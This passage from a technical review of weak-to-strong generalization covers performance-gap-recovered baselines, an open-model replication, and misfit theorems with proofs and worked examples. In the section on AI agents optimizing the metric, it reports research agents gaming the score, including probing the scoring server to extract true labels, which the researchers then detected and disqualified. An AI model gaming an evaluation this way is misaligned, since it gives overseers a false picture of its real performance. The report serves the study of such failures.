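PGR compares the student with its supervisor but doesn't account for what the strong model could do before it saw any weak labels. Suppose the strong model in the first example already answers 78% of the questions correctly when given only a written instruction. Training on weak labels then added only one point, even though PGR is 45%. If the prompted model scores 82%, the training lowered accuracy by three points. It wouldn't make sense in either case to credit the training with correcting the supervisor's errors,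 because the strong model could already give most of the correct answers.

The GPT-4 family had seen many chess games in pretraining, and Burns and colleagues found that some students with much weaker supervisors did worse at chess than the same model prompted without fine-tuning. Such a student can still have a positive PGR, because its supervisor does even worse.

The language results are more favorable to training, at least below the largest model sizes. On seven representative tasks, most model sizes did poorly when prompted without examples, but accuracy rose steeply for the largest models. With five correctly labeled examples in the prompt, the largest models were, on many tasks, competitive with models fine-tuned on true labels. When the supervisor labeled the five examples, prompting the largest models matched or outperformed plain fine-tuning on weak labels, although fine-tuning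 with the confidence loss was generally better. So some of the high PGRs for large students may reflect knowledge that is also easy to elicit by prompting.

In Goel and colleagues' results, the strong models were on average 4.1 points less accurate than their supervisors before training and 3.3 points more accurate after it. The accuracy the strong models already had can't explain that gain.

A prompted baseline can also be too weak. Wen, Ankner and colleagues found that pretrained Llama 3 models often did no better than guessing on their three main benchmarks, even with a carefully optimized prompt. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization, also uses no outside labels. It searches for a set of answers in which the model can predict each answer from the others. The set must also obey simple logical rules, such as that two different answers to a math problem can't both be right. The model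 then trains on those answers. This gave 77.0% accuracy at judging solutions to school math problems and 90.9% on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, compared with 78.1% and 92.0% from training on true labels.

A poor result from prompting therefore doesn't prove that weak labels are necessary. A fairer baseline is the best method that uses no labels. All such methods must fail on some tasks, and Wen, Ankner and colleagues constructed one by defining the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun. Their method did no better than guessing, because nothing in what the model has learned about good poems points to that rule. For a task like this, even flawed labels contain information that the model can't supply.

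*Discrepancies are Virtue* proposes a further comparison, with a strong model trained directly on the small set of true labels that the supervisor usually learns from. The paper's "outperforming ratio" divides this model's excess risk by the student's. When the ratio is below 1, direct training is more accurate and uses fewer resources. The comparison is useful for someone with a few hundred good labels today, but less so for tasks on which nobody can produce good labels.

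### Replication with open models

The interpretability team at EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, repeated the language experiments with openly available models. They used a Qwen1.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters to supervise a Llama 3 model with 8 billion. They tested the models on the datasets from 2023 and two more, for a total of 25, counting SciQ twice (with and without supporting passages). They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model gives a random positive example a higher score than a random negative one.

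On four datasets, the supervisor, student and ceiling all had AUCs above 0.999, which left nothing to recover. PGR was positive on all 21 others. This is good evidence that the basic effect doesn't depend on OpenAI's models, although the default training here included the confidence loss.

Most attempts to increase the gain failed. The team tried relabeling the data with the student's own answers and training a fresh copy on them, for two rounds. It also tried alternative losses, and it used simple classifiers on Llama's internal activations to filter or replace the weak labels. None of these consistently helped, and the activation-based methods did badly on many datasets. One graph omits some extremely low PGRs.

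The confidence loss came closest to helping. It beat plain cross-entropy on 16 of the 21 datasets, but a test of the average difference gave $p = 0.135$ and a rank-based test gave $p = 0.079$. Counting the 16 wins without regard to their size would give about 0.013, so the five losses must have been relatively large. EleutherAI notes that the 2023 results also showed little effect at these model sizes.

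The team suggests that the ordinary method may already draw out nearly all of Llama's knowledge of these tasks. That is possible, since a PGR below 1 could reflect what the ceiling model learned from true labels. But a few failed attempts to improve the method are weak evidence, and Anthropic later found a lot of room for improvement in experiments with a different pair of models.

### AI agents optimizing PGR

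PGR is a convenient target for automated research because it is a single number that a computer can calculate. Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents a pair of small Qwen models and chat preference comparisons with the true labels removed. The agents could run experiments, share findings and submit predictions to a server that returned their PGR. Two of the researchers had already spent seven days tuning four published methods, and their best PGR was 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, or 800 agent-hours, and cost about $18,000.

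The researchers then tried two of the agents' methods on math and coding tasks, adjusting settings but not the methods. Anthropic reports that the best method had a PGR of 0.94 on math and 0.47 on coding, which was still about double the human baseline. The other had a PGR of 0.75 on math but reduced performance on coding. It relied heavily on the strong model's prompted answers, which were much less accurate for code.

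A trial on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system produced an improvement of half a point, which was within the noise. Anthropic's summary says the trial used the agents' most effective method, but the full report identifies it as a method that had scored 0.78 on the chat data. This method estimates how trustworthy each weak label is and combines the label with the strong model's own prompted preference. On the production data, those preferences were too weak to correct many labels, and the researchers suspect that they prompted the model too simply. The trial is therefore only weak evidence about the method that scored 0.97.

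It is also unclear how much of a PGR of 0.97 comes from a student learning from flawed labels and improving on them. Wen, Qiu and colleagues deliberately allowed any method of getting good answers out of the strong model. One of the agents' methods, which scored 0.93, first looks inside the strong model for a direction that separates better replies from worse ones, without using labels. It then uses the weak labels to decide which end of the direction means "better", and trains mostly on examples where the weak label agrees with the direction. Finally, it adjusts the model so that its answers are confident and don't change when the two replies swap places. The weak labels matter, but much of the information comes from the strong model itself.

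The agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem:

- On math, they noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct, and used that instead of the supervisor's labels.
- On coding, they grouped solutions by which model had probably written them, since some models were right more often. They also ran the code against tests and read off the result.
- They extracted true labels from the scoring server. With $n$ test items, changing one answer moves PGR by $1/(n \times \text{gap})$, up if the new answer is right and down if it is wrong. Agents picked the five items they were least sure of and looked up the answers this way.

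Anthropic detected and disqualified these entries. A less obvious problem is that unlimited submissions let the test set guide development, so the 0.97 is probably somewhat too high. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was very strict, around ten over hundreds of hours. Testing on math questions from a different source and on harder coding questions didn't expose the shortcuts, because the same patterns held there. The best method's transfer to new tasks is more convincing evidence for it than its original score.

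### From weak models to human supervisors

Burns and colleagues warn that PGRs measured between models may overstate what would happen with human supervisors, partly because a strong model may find human errors easier to imitate than a small model's. When they put the supervisor's answer in every prompt, the PGR was near zero. This shows that easy imitation can eliminate the gain, but it doesn't show how easily a model imitates people.

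Wen, Ankner and colleagues used real human labels on a task that language models do much better than people, deciding which of two blog posts was written by a man. Five annotators were right on 60% of the test pairs, while a Llama model trained on true labels reached about 80%. The model scored below 80% when prompted with examples the annotators had labeled. This result is consistent with the predicted failure, but the model could have scored lower without imitating any human errors. The annotators were right on only 53.8% of the 48 examples, and labels so close to chance barely specify the task. A direct test would train the same student on human labels and on a small model's labels of equal accuracy, then compare the gains.

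The other reason is that pretraining data already contains human-level answers to many of these tasks. Simple science questions like those in SciQ are very likely to appear in some form in the pretraining data of the GPT-4 family. Abilities beyond the human level might not appear there so directly, and could be harder to elicit. The image experiment avoids this problem because DINO saw no labels in pretraining. Its PGRs of 42% and 58% show that weak labels can elicit knowledge that a model acquired without seeing the answers. But training a linear classifier on image features differs greatly from training a language model to judge code.

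Yao and colleagues' experiments with pretraining snapshots bear on this only indirectly. When used as students, roughly the first 15 of 154 snapshots of a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model failed to outperform their supervisor at judging which replies were more helpful or harmless, while later snapshots succeeded. How well a linear classifier could read the right answer from a snapshot's activations predicted the student's performance better than the snapshot's pretraining loss did. That fits the idea that the gain depends on how the model represents the task, but later snapshots had also been trained on more human judgments about helpfulness and harm, so the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

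The blog task comes closer to testing an ability beyond the human level. Without any external labels, Internal Coherence Maximization reached 79.7%, almost the same as training on true labels and far above the annotators. So a model's ability can exceed that of the available human supervisors and still be easy to elicit. However, bloggers often mention their gender, so the pretraining data may have included many posts along with the blogger's gender, even though the annotators couldn't work it out from the text.

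## Misfit under squared error

An evaluator needs true labels to compute the gain or PGR, but not to compute misfit. Misfit is the student's average loss when the weak labels serve as the answer key. For numerical predictions and squared loss it is

$$M = \mathbb{E}(s-w)^2,$$

where $s$ is the student's prediction and $w$ the supervisor's. Anyone who can run both models on a sample of unlabeled inputs can estimate it. The inputs should be fresh, because a student may have memorized the weak labels it trained on. Misfit is the numerical counterpart of disagreement, except that it also reflects how far apart the two answers are.

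*Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur, 2024) proves that, under certain assumptions, the student's gain is at least as large as its misfit. The paper interprets misfit as the erroneous knowledge that the student did not learn from its supervisor.

The coin-flip example in the first section shows that such a theorem needs a strong assumption, because the same misfit accompanied a loss in one world and a gain in the other. In both worlds, the true answer had a component that the student couldn't represent. The theorem assumes that there is no such component.

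### The projection theorem

A pretrained network converts each input into a list of numbers, called the input's representation. In the theorem's setting, fine-tuning leaves the network unchanged and fits only a simple function, called the head, on top of the representation. Charikar and colleagues attribute the difference between weak and strong models to the quality of their representations. In their analogy, someone who already speaks Spanish and French can build most of Italian from familiar parts, while someone who speaks only English can't.

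Let $\mathcal{S}$ be the set of all functions the student can produce by changing its head. The theorem makes three assumptions:

1. $\mathcal{S}$ is convex. For any two functions in the set, every weighted average of them is also in the set. Linear heads satisfy this, since an average of two linear functions is linear.
2. Training finds the exact minimum. The student is the function in $\mathcal{S}$ with the lowest misfit over the whole distribution of inputs, not just over a training sample.
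3. The truth is realizable, meaning that the true function $y$ is itself in $\mathcal{S}$.

Write $L_w = \mathbb{E}(w-y)^2$ for the supervisor's true error and $L_s = \mathbb{E}(s-y)^2$ for the student's. Theorem 1 then states that

$$L_s \le L_w - M.$$

It assumes nothing about how accurate the supervisor is or how anyone trained it.

The proof treats functions as points in space, with the average squared difference between two functions as the squared distance between them. The student is then the projection of the supervisor onto $\mathcal{S}$, which is the point of $\mathcal{S}$ closest to $w$. Splitting $w-y$ into $(w-s)+(s-y)$ and squaring gives

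$$L_w = M + L_s + 2\,\mathbb{E}[(w-s)(s-y)],$$

so the theorem holds if the last term is not negative.

To see that it isn't, take a small step from the student toward the truth, to $s_t = s + t(y-s)$ with $t$ between 0 and 1. Realizability puts $y$ in $\mathcal{S}$, and convexity then puts $s_t$ there too. Since $s$ is the closest point to $w$, $s_t$ can't be closer:

$$\mathbb{E}(s_t-w)^2 = M + 2t\,\mathbb{E}[(w-s)(s-y)] + t^2 L_s \;\ge\; M.$$

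Subtracting $M$ and dividing by $t$ leaves $2\,\mathbb{E}[(w-s)(s-y)] + tL_s \ge 0$. As $t$ goes to zero, the second term vanishes, so the first must be at least zero, which completes the proof.

The supervisor, student and truth form a triangle with an angle of at least 90 degrees at the student. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared distance from supervisor to truth equals the sum of the other two squared distances when the angle is exactly 90 degrees, and it is larger when the angle is wider.

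With a linear head of unrestricted size, the angle is exactly 90 degrees. The student can then also move away from the truth and stay inside $\mathcal{S}$, so the same argument with negative $t$ shows that the last term can't be positive either. The gain therefore equals the misfit. Li and Cai prove this identity for every linear class of students.

### An example in the plane

Suppose there are only two possible inputs. Each model is then a point in the plane whose coordinates are its predictions on the two inputs. The errors below are squared distances, not divided by two to average over the inputs.

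The student can reach only points on the horizontal axis, so it always predicts 0 on the second input. The supervisor is at $(3,2)$. The student moves to the nearest point on the axis, $(3,0)$, so the misfit is $2^2 = 4$. The gain depends on the true values on the two inputs.

| Truth | Supervisor's error | Student's error | Misfit | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(1,0)$ | 8 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| $(1,1)$ | 5 | 5 | 4 | 0 |
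| $(1,2)$ | 4 | 8 | 4 | −4 |

On the first input, the student copies the supervisor's prediction of 3, including its error. On the second, it replaces the supervisor's prediction of 2 with 0, which is a correction if the true value is 0 and a mistake if it is 2. Realizability means that the student can represent the true function, so the part of the supervisor's predictions that the student discards because it can't represent it is all error.

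If the truth lies at height $b$ above the axis, the gain is $(2-b)^2 - b^2 = 4 - 4b$. If the truth is below the axis ($b < 0$), the gain is larger than the misfit; at $(1,-1)$ it is 8. So the student doesn't have to do worse when realizability fails, but the guarantee no longer holds.

In the middle row, the strong ceiling, which is the same strong model trained on true labels, would end up at $(1,0)$, with an error of 1 compared with the supervisor's 5. Although the ceiling is far better than the supervisor, the student gains nothing and its PGR is zero. Misfit therefore doesn't guarantee a gain, even when the strong model would do well with good labels.

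Misfit also doesn't measure how good the student is. If the supervisor moves up to $(3,10)$ and the truth stays at $(1,0)$, misfit and gain both rise to 100, but the student still lands on $(3,0)$ with an error of 4. A supervisor at $(3,0)$ already lies on the axis, so the student copies it and both misfit and gain are zero. Mulgund and Pabbaraju note that this happens whenever the student's class contains the supervisor's function. Charikar and colleagues suggest looking for supervisors that produce a large misfit, but the student is no better off with the supervisor at $(3,10)$ than with the one at $(3,0)$.

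### What convexity and exact minimization contribute

Without convexity, a student can do worse than its supervisor even when it could represent the truth. Suppose the student can produce only two functions, the points $(1,0)$ and $(4,0)$, and the truth is $(1,0)$. The supervisor at $(3,2)$ is at a squared distance of 8 from the first point and 5 from the second, so the student's closest fit is $(4,0)$. The student's error is 9 and the supervisor's is 8, so the gain is −1 even though the misfit is 5. If the student could also produce the points in between, its closest fit would be $(3,0)$ and the gain would be 4.

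The gain can be larger than the misfit when the convex class has edges. If the student can reach only the points from 0 to 2 on the axis, the supervisor at $(3,2)$ projects to the endpoint $(2,0)$, and the misfit is 5. With the truth at $(1,0)$, the gain is 7, because the limit on the student's predictions also removes some of the supervisor's error along the axis.

Exact minimization matters because ordinary training is often designed not to achieve it. Regularization, for example, shrinks predictions toward zero. Li and Cai give a one-dimensional example in which the true value is 1 and the student's training rule halves every label. If the supervisor's label is 2, the student's prediction is correct, and gain and misfit are both 1. If the supervisor's label is 1, the student predicts 0.5, so misfit is 0.25 and gain is −0.25, even though the student could have represented the true value.

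Early stopping has a similar effect and can help a great deal. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) analyses two-layer networks whose first layer is random and fixed, so a model's strength is its width. The supervisor fits the truth as well as its limited width allows. The student is infinitely wide and starts by predicting zero everywhere. If it is trained to convergence, it reproduces the supervisor exactly, so misfit and gain are both zero, as the theorem would predict.

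The student learns some patterns in the labels much faster than others. Most of the supervisor's errors involve patterns that take longer to learn than the true one, so if training stops at the right moment, the student has learned the true pattern but very little of those errors. Oliveira and Paquette find that, with this stopping time, the student's error scales as the square of the supervisor's when the true function is made up of patterns of a single complexity. If the supervisor's error is 1% of the variance in the true answers, the student's would be on the order of 0.01%. They also show that no stopping time can beat this rate. These results are for formulas that approximate the networks' errors, and Oliveira and Paquette's simulations match the formulas closely.

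In this setting, misfit falls steadily throughout training, from the average squared size of the weak labels to zero. The gain starts negative, because a student that predicts zero everywhere does worse than any reasonable supervisor. It then rises to a peak and falls back to zero. A student with a large misfit may therefore have barely begun to learn. Theorem 1 doesn't apply to such a student, because it hasn't reached a minimum yet.

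### Small violations of the assumptions

No real model represents the truth exactly, and training uses a finite sample. Theorem 2 allows for both. Let $\varepsilon$ be the lowest true error that any function in $\mathcal{S}$ achieves, which is the strong ceiling's error with unlimited true labels. Let $n$ be the number of weak labels, and suppose that all the functions involved have bounded outputs. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

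$$L_s \le L_w - M + O(\sqrt{\varepsilon}) + O\!\left(\frac{C}{n}\right)^{1/4} + O\!\left(\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{n}\right)^{1/4},$$

where $C$ measures how complex the set $\mathcal{S}$ is. The class still has to be convex, and the student still has to minimize the loss exactly, though now on the sample.

Because of the square root, the first error term can be significant even when $\varepsilon$ is small. In the plane, a truth at height $b$ has $\varepsilon = b^2$, and the gain is $4-4\sqrt\varepsilon$. At a height of 0.1, $\varepsilon$ is 0.01, but the gain falls from 4 to 3.6. The gain stays positive as long as $\varepsilon$ is less than 1, which is a quarter of the misfit. The exact formula that Li and Cai derive for the gain without realizability implies that, for every linear class, the gain is positive whenever $\varepsilon$ is less than a quarter of the misfit. This is a useful rule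 of thumb, but checking it requires true labels because $\varepsilon$ is an error against the truth.

The general bound is much looser. With unlimited data, the proof by Charikar and colleagues gives the first error term as

$$2\varepsilon + 2\sqrt{\varepsilon L_w} + 2\sqrt{\varepsilon A},$$

where $A$ is the squared distance between the student and the best function in $\mathcal{S}$. For the truth at $(1,1)$, $\varepsilon$ is 1, $L_w$ is 5 and $A$ is 4, so the term comes to about 10.5. The theorem then guarantees only that the student's error is below 11.5, when the student's actual error is 5 and so is the supervisor's. Theorem 2 establishes that the result degrades gradually as realizability fails. It rarely certifies a gain for a particular pair of models.

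The terms for finite data shrink slowly. With $n$ weak labels, the student's misfit is within roughly $\sqrt{C/n}$ of the lowest possible value. By convexity, the student's squared distance from the ideal student is at most of the same order. Turning that distance into an error against the truth requires a second square root, so halving these terms takes 16 times as many weak labels.

Xu and colleagues object that theorems of this kind assume realizability without explaining why a larger student would help. For squared loss, they prove an inequality that needs neither convexity nor realizability. It holds on average over repeated training of both models. Let $\bar w$ be the average of all the supervisors that could have produced a given student, and let $\mathbb{E}$ now also average over training runs. Then

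$$\mathbb{E}(s-y)^2 \le \mathbb{E}(w-y)^2 - \mathbb{E}(s-w)^2 + 2\sqrt{\mathbb{E}(s-y)^2\;\mathbb{E}(s-\bar w)^2}.$$

The error term vanishes when the student equals $\bar w$. Such a student keeps what the possible supervisors have in common and drops the peculiarities of the one it learned from. Errors that all the supervisors share remain in the average, so they add nothing to the gain.

Nobody can compute $\bar w$ in practice, and the error term also contains the student's unknown true error. Xu and colleagues use a regression example to show that the term can vanish. The supervisor has $d$ random weights, each with variance $B$, and the student has many more random features but only $n < d$ weak labels. As the models grow, the average misfit approaches $B(1-n/d)$ and the error term approaches zero. With half as many labels as weights, the student avoids half of the supervisor's random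 variation. As in Zeinalpour and Najafi's analysis, the student has too few labels to copy its supervisor. The example is extreme, though, because the part of the function that all supervisors share becomes negligible in this limit, so the student has almost no signal to lose.

### Synthetic experiments

Charikar and colleagues first tested the theorem on artificial data, where they could compute every error. Each input was a list of eight random numbers. A random five-layer network turned it into 16 features, and the true answer to each task was a random linear function of those features.

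The supervisor was a two-layer network, and the student had eight layers. The researchers pretrained both on ten tasks with 2,000 examples each and then froze everything but the linear heads. For each of 100 new tasks, they fitted the supervisor's head to 2,000 true labels and the student's head to 2,000 weak labels, and measured gain and misfit on fresh inputs.

The experiment had three versions. In the first, the student received the true features, which made the truth realizable. In the second, the student learned its features in pretraining. In the third, both models were copies of the true network with random noise added to the weights, five times as much for the supervisor as for the student. In all three, the gain almost exactly equaled the misfit.

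The realizable version is a weak test of the theory. For a linear head and a realizable truth, gain equals misfit by algebra, so the match mainly confirms that training found the minimum. The other two versions are more informative because the student couldn't represent the truth exactly. Even there, gain and misfit would match closely if the student was nearly right, because both would roughly equal the supervisor's error.

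The experiments also included heads that made the class non-convex by passing the linear output through a tanh, ReLU or sigmoid function. The gain still followed the misfit closely, so convexity, though sufficient, may not be necessary in practice, at least when the true function has the same form as the student's head.

### When misfit measures a loss

The same researchers then reversed the roles, so that the eight-layer network supervised the two-layer one. They did the same with the noisy copies of the true network, using the more accurate copy as the supervisor. The plots mirrored the earlier ones, in that a larger misfit now went with a larger loss of accuracy, and the two were about equal in size.

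This happened because the supervisor's labels were now almost perfect, so the student's distance from them was about the same as its distance from the truth. In the plane, this corresponds to placing the truth at the supervisor's position, $(3,2)$. The supervisor then has no error, the student has an error of 4, and misfit is still 4.

Charikar and colleagues also produced this reversal without swapping the models. They cut pretraining to five tasks with 250 examples each and again had the two-layer network supervise the eight-layer one. With so little data, the larger network learned worse features than the smaller one, and misfit again measured a loss. They conclude that "strong" should refer to the model with the better representation, not the larger model.

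For an evaluator without true labels, this is a serious limitation. Misfit gives the approximate size of the change in error, but its sign depends on which model represents the task better, and that is often the question the evaluator wanted to answer. Without assumptions, misfit only limits how far apart the two errors can be:

$$\left|\sqrt{L_s}-\sqrt{L_w}\right| \le \sqrt{M}.$$

Like the bound from disagreement in classification, this allows a loss as well as a gain.

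### Molecules, essays and reviews

The tests on real data also trained only linear heads, on models that other researchers had pretrained or that the team pretrained itself.

- For molecules, the student was MolBERT, a 12-layer language model for chemical structures. The supervisors were eight two-layer models of the same kind, with internal widths from 8 to 96 against MolBERT's 768, and with two passes through the pretraining data instead of 100. The models predicted solubility in water (the ESOL dataset), the energy released when a molecule dissolves in water (FreeSolv) and the tendency to dissolve in fat rather than water (Lipop). The team ran every combination on three different splits of the data.
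- For essays by pupils learning English, the models predicted scores from 1 to 5 for cohesion, syntax, vocabulary, phraseology, grammar and conventions. The student was a BERT language model with 110 million parameters, and smaller versions of BERT supervised it.
- For French reviews of public services, the models predicted a rating from 0 to 4. The student was CamemBERT-large, with 335 million parameters, and the supervisors were eight smaller French models.

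Charikar and colleagues report that misfit accurately characterizes the gain on the molecular data and that the essays and reviews largely follow the same trend. They show this in plots of gain against misfit but give no numerical measure of fit.

Their tables for the molecular data list the student's true error next to $L_w - M$, which should be an upper bound on it. The student's average error exceeds this bound for all eight supervisors on all three datasets, so misfit overstated the gain in all 24 cases. The overstatement was small on Lipop, between 0.04 and 0.17, with student errors of 1.07 to 1.24. It was between 1.1 and 3.4 on ESOL, with student errors of 1.4 to 3.4, and between 0.1 and 6.5 on FreeSolv.

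$L_w - M$, the upper limit that Theorem 1 places on the student's error, is negative for four supervisors on ESOL and one on FreeSolv. A squared error can't be negative, so the theorem's conditions must fail in these cases. With the widest supervisor on ESOL, for example, the limit is −0.89 and the student's error is 1.39. The paper acknowledges that the error terms of Theorem 2 are not negligible here. Mulgund and Pabbaraju, who extend the theorem to cross-entropy, also found gains smaller than the misfit on real data, and they attribute much of the difference to a failure of realizability.

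These datasets are small. The error terms combine the limits of MolBERT's features with the effects of limited data, and the tables can't separate the two. The tables show that misfit can rise and fall with the gain across supervisors and still be a poor estimate of the gain's size.

### Choosing among trained students

Suppose someone has trained the same strong model separately on labels from several supervisors and wants to use the most accurate of the resulting students. Theorem 1 suggests picking the student with the lowest $L_w - M$, the supervisor's true error minus the misfit. Even if the bound is wrong in absolute terms, it may still rank the students correctly.

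Charikar and colleagues tried the rule on the molecular data. The last column below is the rank correlation between the bound and the student's true error, calculated from their averages over the three splits. A correlation of 1 would mean that the bound ranked all eight students correctly.

| Dataset | Width of the chosen supervisor | Chosen student's error | Lowest error of any student | Rank correlation |
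|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lipop | 96 | 1.07 | 1.07 | 0.93 |
| ESOL | 96 | 1.39 | 1.39 | 0.64 |
| FreeSolv | 32 | 5.00 | 3.84 | 0.57 |

The rule ranked the best student first on both Lipop and ESOL. On Lipop, its only mistakes were swaps between neighbouring students. On ESOL, it made larger mistakes further down the list. It ranked the student of the width-12 supervisor above that of the width-24 supervisor, although the first student had an error of 3.44 and the second 1.63.

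On FreeSolv, the rule picked the fourth-best student, whose error was 30% higher than the best student's. Results varied widely between splits (the bound for the chosen student was −0.16 with a standard deviation of 1.03), so another set of splits might well have produced a different choice.

Always choosing the widest supervisor would have worked as well as the rule. It gives the same students on Lipop and ESOL, and on FreeSolv it gives one with an error of 4.78, slightly better than the rule's choice. The tables don't list the supervisors' own errors, so they don't show whether subtracting misfit works better than choosing the most accurate supervisor. The experiments support the rule as a rough guide, but they don't show that subtracting misfit improves it much.

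The rule also has a practical problem, because it requires $L_w$, the supervisor's error against the truth. Someone with enough true labels to measure $L_w$ could usually measure the students' errors directly on the same examples, without assuming convexity or realizability. The rule helps only when $L_w$ is known but the labeled examples are unavailable, for instance because another organization measured it on private data. The inputs in that measurement would also have to resemble the ones used to measure misfit.

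With one supervisor and several candidate students, $L_w$ is the same for every student, so the rule reduces to picking the student with the largest misfit, which requires no true labels. But the rule favours a student too limited to learn the task, since such a student will be far from the weak labels too.

With several supervisors, misfit alone can't replace the rule even when all the assumptions hold. Suppose the example in the plane has a second supervisor at $(1.5, 1)$, whose student lands on $(1.5, 0)$. The misfits are 4 for the first student and 1 for the second. If the truth is $(1,0)$, the second student is better, with an error of 0.25 against 4. If the truth is $(3,0)$, the first student has no error and the second has an error of 2.25. In both cases the truth is realizable and each student's gain equals its misfit. Li and Cai prove in general that realizability determines every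 student's gain but not which student is best. The missing information is each supervisor's initial error, which is 8 for the first and 1.25 for the second when the truth is $(1,0)$, and 4 and 3.25 when it is $(3,0)$.

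## Misfit in classification

Most weak-to-strong experiments use classification tasks, where a model gives each possible answer a probability. Counting disagreements ignores how confident the models are, and squared error isn't the usual training loss for such tasks. Mulgund and Pabbaraju prove that the link between misfit and gain also holds for cross-entropy. Their result requires the student to minimize a different measure of misfit, one that compares the student and supervisor in the opposite direction from ordinary training.

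### KL divergence and its direction

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. If $p_k$ and $q_k$ are the probabilities that two models give to answer $k$, it is

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_k p_k \ln\frac{p_k}{q_k},$$

which is zero when the two models agree exactly and positive otherwise. Cross-entropy is this divergence plus a term that depends only on $p$:

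$$-\sum_k p_k \ln q_k = \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) + H(p), \qquad H(p) = -\sum_k p_k\ln p_k.$$

$H(p)$ is the entropy of $p$, which is high when $p$ is uncertain. When $p$ is the truth, $H(p)$ is the same for supervisor and student, so it cancels in the gain. A gain in cross-entropy is therefore also a gain in KL divergence.

Unlike squared distance, KL divergence depends on the order of its arguments. Suppose one model gives "yes" a probability of 50% and another gives it 99%. Then $\mathrm{KL}(0.5\,\|\,0.99)$ is 1.61, but $\mathrm{KL}(0.99\,\|\,0.5)$ is only 0.64. The first number is larger because KL divergence is large when the second argument gives a very low probability to an answer that is likely under the first. Here the second argument gives "no" 1% and the first gives it 50%.

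Squared distance and KL divergence both belong to a family called Bregman divergences. To build one, take a function $\varphi$ whose graph curves upward everywhere, draw the tangent at $b$, and measure how far the graph lies above that tangent at $a$:

$$D(a,b) = \varphi(a)-\varphi(b)-\varphi'(b)(a-b).$$

With $\varphi(x)=x^2$ this is $(a-b)^2$. With $\varphi(p) = p\ln p + (1-p)\ln(1-p)$ it is the KL divergence between two yes-or-no predictions.

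### The cross-entropy inequality

The projection proof for squared error carries over to Bregman divergences under a mild technical condition. Let $\mathrm{CE}(y,w)$ and $\mathrm{CE}(y,s)$ be the cross-entropies of supervisor and student against the truth. As before, the set of functions the student can produce has to be convex and contain the truth. If the student minimizes the average of $\mathrm{KL}(s\,\|\,w)$ over that set, then

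$$\mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{CE}(y,s) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{CE}(y,w) - \mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{KL}(s\,\|\,w).$$

In classification, the gain is at least the misfit, measured as $\mathrm{KL}(s\,\|\,w)$, with the student as the first argument. But ordinary training minimizes $\mathrm{CE}(w,s)$, which is equivalent to minimizing $\mathrm{KL}(w\,\|\,s)$, where the supervisor comes first.

To see why the order matters, let $y$, $w$ and $s$ be probabilities of "yes", and write $\ell(p)=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ for the log-odds of $p$. Any three such probabilities satisfy

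$$\mathrm{KL}(y\,\|\,w) = \mathrm{KL}(y\,\|\,s) + \mathrm{KL}(s\,\|\,w) + (y-s)\bigl(\ell(s)-\ell(w)\bigr).$$

The inequality holds if the last term is not negative on average. That average is the rate at which $\mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{KL}(s\,\|\,w)$ changes as the student moves in a straight line toward the truth. Convexity allows this move, and the rate can't be negative because the student already minimizes $\mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{KL}(s\,\|\,w)$. For a student that minimizes $\mathrm{KL}(w\,\|\,s)$, the corresponding rate is a different expression whose sign doesn't determine the sign of the last term.

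*Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice* independently reached the same inequality. It also reported an attempt to prove the inequality for the ordinary direction and concluded that a proof would need a further assumption.

Suppose the student can't distinguish two equally common inputs, so it has to give both the same probability of "yes". The supervisor gives one 50% and the other 99%. Ordinary training averages these probabilities, so the student gives both inputs 74.5%, while reversed training averages the log-odds, which results in 90.9%. In the table below, the true probability is the same for both inputs, so the truth is realizable, and losses are KL divergences from the truth.

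| True probability of "yes" | Supervisor's loss | Gain, ordinary training | Gain, reversed training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.26 |
| 90% | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.26 |
| 99% | 0.32 | 0.07 | 0.26 |

The reversed student has a misfit of 0.26, and its gain equals this in every row. The ordinary student has a misfit of 0.19 in the direction it minimizes, but its gain ranges from about a third of that to more than three times that. Reversing the divergence lets an evaluator infer the gain from the misfit if the assumptions hold. It doesn't necessarily produce a better student, since the ordinary student gains far more when the true probability is 50%.

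The reversed loss also requires soft labels, because $\mathrm{KL}(s\,\|\,w)$ is infinite if the student gives nonzero probability to an answer that the weak label gives zero probability.

### Averaging several heads

The convexity assumption fails for the standard classifier head, which computes log-odds as a linear function of the model's representation and then converts them into probabilities. The set of possible log-odds is convex, as for any linear head, but the conversion to probabilities is nonlinear, so a single head usually cannot produce the average of two heads' probabilities.

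For example, suppose the representation is a single number $x$ and each head computes its log-odds as $ax$ for some weight $a$. A head with $a=0$ gives 50% at both $x=1$ and $x=2$. A head with $a=\ln 9$ gives 90% at $x=1$ and 98.8% at $x=2$. The average of the two heads is 70% at $x=1$ and 74.4% at $x=2$. A single head that gives 70% at $x=1$ must give 84.5% at $x=2$, so no single head matches the average.

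Mulgund and Pabbaraju therefore give the student $k$ heads on the same representation and use a weighted average of their probabilities as its answer. Training chooses both the heads and the weights. With enough heads, the student can produce every possible average, which makes the set convex, but the number of heads needed can grow with the number of possible inputs.

With a fixed $k$, the inequality holds up to an error of order $1/\sqrt{k}$ for yes-or-no questions and $\sqrt{c/k}$ for $c$ classes. The proof starts from the best average of any number of heads and draws $k$ heads from it at random. Some such draw has a misfit within order $1/k$ of the best possible. The proof then uses a square root to turn this closeness to the ideal student into a bound on the loss against the truth, so halving the error term takes four times as many heads. The heads' probabilities also must not be too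 close to zero, which a penalty on large weights can ensure.

The constants in the proof are large. The main error term is $\rho^{3/2}\sqrt{c/4k}$, where $\rho$ is the average, over inputs, of one divided by the smallest probability any allowed head can give. If that smallest probability is 10% on every input, $\rho$ is 10, and the error term is 2.2 for 100 heads on a yes-or-no task. A student that always answers 50% has a cross-entropy of only 0.69, so the theorem gives no useful guarantee at this size. Mulgund and Pabbaraju acknowledge that their experiments fit the inequality much more closely than the theorem suggests.

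### Synthetic and real data

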